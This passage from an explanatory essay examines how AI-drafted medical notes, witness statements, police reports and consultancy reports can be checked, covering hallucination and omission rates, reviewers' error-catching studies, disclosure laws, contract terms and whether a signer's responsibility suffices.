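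Witnesses are treated differently because their own words are the evidence. If a model turns "I think the light was red" into "the light was red", there is no source document to check it against. Some lawyers complain in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* that nobody has defined "influenced", and that it could cover even routine preparation and research. The complaint is fair, because a witness who asks a chatbot to explain a contract before giving a statement may not know what to declare.

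### Medical notes from recorded consultations

A medical "scribe" works much like Draft One. It records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Like Draft One, it misses what nobody says aloud. If a doctor listens to a patient's chest and says nothing, the recording contains no finding, so "chest clear" in the draft is unsupported unless the doctor adds it from memory.

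Some of these products link claims to evidence. In the American product Abridge, a doctor can select part of a note and go to the matching part of the transcript and recording. This is much more useful than a notice that AI wrote the note. But a claim can be inaccurate even when its link leads to the right passage. If the patient said "my chest felt a bit tight last week" and the note records "chest pain", the note overstates the symptom. If the hospital deletes the recording once the doctor signs, anyone who later disputes the note can at best check it against a transcript that may itself be wrong.

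In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences in 450 model-written medical notes. They found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of them major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences they should have covered.

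At a rate of 1.47% and about 29 sentences per note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have to catch about eight hallucinated sentences a day, three or four of them major. The figures combine several versions of the system, including early ones, and current models may do better. The researchers were developing their own scribe, but that would give them a reason to report fewer errors.

Links don't help with omissions, because a missing symptom has no sentence to select. To find omissions, the doctor has to check whether each important point in the transcript appears in the note.

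California's AB 3030 requires a notice on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, but waives it if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. By contrast, SB 524 requires the notice on a police report even after the officer has reviewed and signed it. The medical rule treats review as a substitute for disclosure, so its effectiveness depends on the quality of the review.

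### Government reports and contracts

Governments had begun asking suppliers about AI before the faulty Deloitte reports came to light. A British procurement note from 2024 suggests questions public buyers can ask about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and would use it to deliver the service. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI.

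The Australian welfare report shows the limits of disclosing AI use. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the work had involved an Azure OpenAI system. The department should have known this from the start, but the disclosure didn't identify which findings had lost their evidence when Deloitte removed the false references.

A buyer who wants to be able to check a report therefore needs a contract that requires more than disclosure. The table applies terms from the other settings to a consultancy report.

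| Contract term | What the buyer gets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Knowledge that a model was involved | Which claims are unsupported |
| A named person signs | Someone to hold responsible | Whether that person checked anything |
| The supplier keeps the first AI draft | A way to see what people changed | Whether either version is right |
| The supplier delivers a claim register with the evidence | A path from each claim to its source | Whether the source is reliable, and what the report left out |
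| Payment depends on a sample check | A reason for the supplier to check first | Errors outside the sample |

The timing of the buyer's check matters as much as the contract's terms. Newfoundland and Labrador had already paid for its health plan when reporters found the false references. A buyer who checks the register before accepting the report can still refuse it. Some evidence, such as interviews with patients or staff, may be confidential, so the contract should also name someone who can inspect it on the buyer's behalf.

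Governments also write their own reports, so there may be no supplier to penalise, as was the case when the South African minister withdrew the draft AI policy. An official who signs such a document needs the same register.

### How much human reviewers catch

Nearly all these rules assume that the person who signs the document will find the errors. There is little evidence on whether signers do, and what exists isn't reassuring.

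*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged. The sample is small, and doctors may take more care with real patients, although they may also have less time.

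If a report has 200 claims, eight of them unsupported, and a reviewer catches a third of those eight, five or six remain on average. A second reviewer with the same success rate would leave three or four if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but both will probably miss the most plausible unsupported claims.

Citation checks can also fail. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Anthropic told the court that a manual citation check had missed the false details, and the court wondered how that was possible. One explanation is that the citation led to a real article, so a person who only followed the link would have seen nothing wrong.

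There is little direct evidence on how long it takes to properly review an AI-drafted police report or medical note. EFF found mixed results on whether Draft One saves officers any time. The tests by Slobodkin and colleagues described earlier suggest that checking is much faster when a citation leads to a short passage. Links that precise would also help police officers, who could play ten seconds of a recording instead of watching an hour of it.

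Checking every report against the footage need not take a prohibitive amount of staff time. At an assumed 20 minutes each, checking Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would take 1,000 hours over four months, or one to two full-time staff. Long incidents would take far more than 20 minutes, but a department that saves time on drafting could use some of it for these checks.

### Whether a signature is enough

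The Civil Justice Council consulted lawyers on a proposal that a document bearing the name of the lawyer responsible for it should need no further rules on AI. The alternative was a specific declaration of AI use. Most respondents thought that lawyers' existing duties were sufficient, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026). The Council agreed in its final report. It also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name the AI tools they used, as Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports.

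There are good reasons for this position. A lawyer who signs a false statement can lose money or a career, whoever or whatever drafted it. A declaration adds little if nearly every lawyer uses AI for something, because judges will see it on every filing and stop noticing it. It could also become an excuse, in the way that an officer might blame the program for a false statement in a police report. (The lawyers who replied had an interest in avoiding more rules, but that doesn't make them wrong.)

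The main objection to requiring a signature is that it shows who is to blame after an error comes to light but may do little to prevent the error. In each of the following cases, someone was responsible for the document but the check did not happen. The barrister in *Ayinde* had signed the document with the five false cases. The Delaware lawyer knew more about AI policy than most of his colleagues. Axon told one police department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts at least three times.

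A signature is a better safeguard when someone else has a reason to doubt the document. In a lawsuit, the other side has the motive and the means to look up every case, so anyone who signs carelessly risks being caught. This is probably why the Civil Justice Council's approach is reasonable for legal arguments. But a defendant in a criminal case may plead guilty before anyone compares the police report with the footage. A patient may never read a medical note, and the next doctor will usually trust it. A minister who receives a consultant's report may want its conclusions to be true. In those settings, accuracy depends more on the person who signs, and others are less likely to check that person's work.

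A signature is more useful when it refers to a specific check, such as "I compared each claim in the attached register with the evidence listed beside it." Someone else can test that statement by repeating the comparison for a few rows, whereas "I have reviewed this report" could mean that the signer only skimmed it. An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting a few known errors in drafts, counting how many they catch, and removing the rest before anyone relies on the report.
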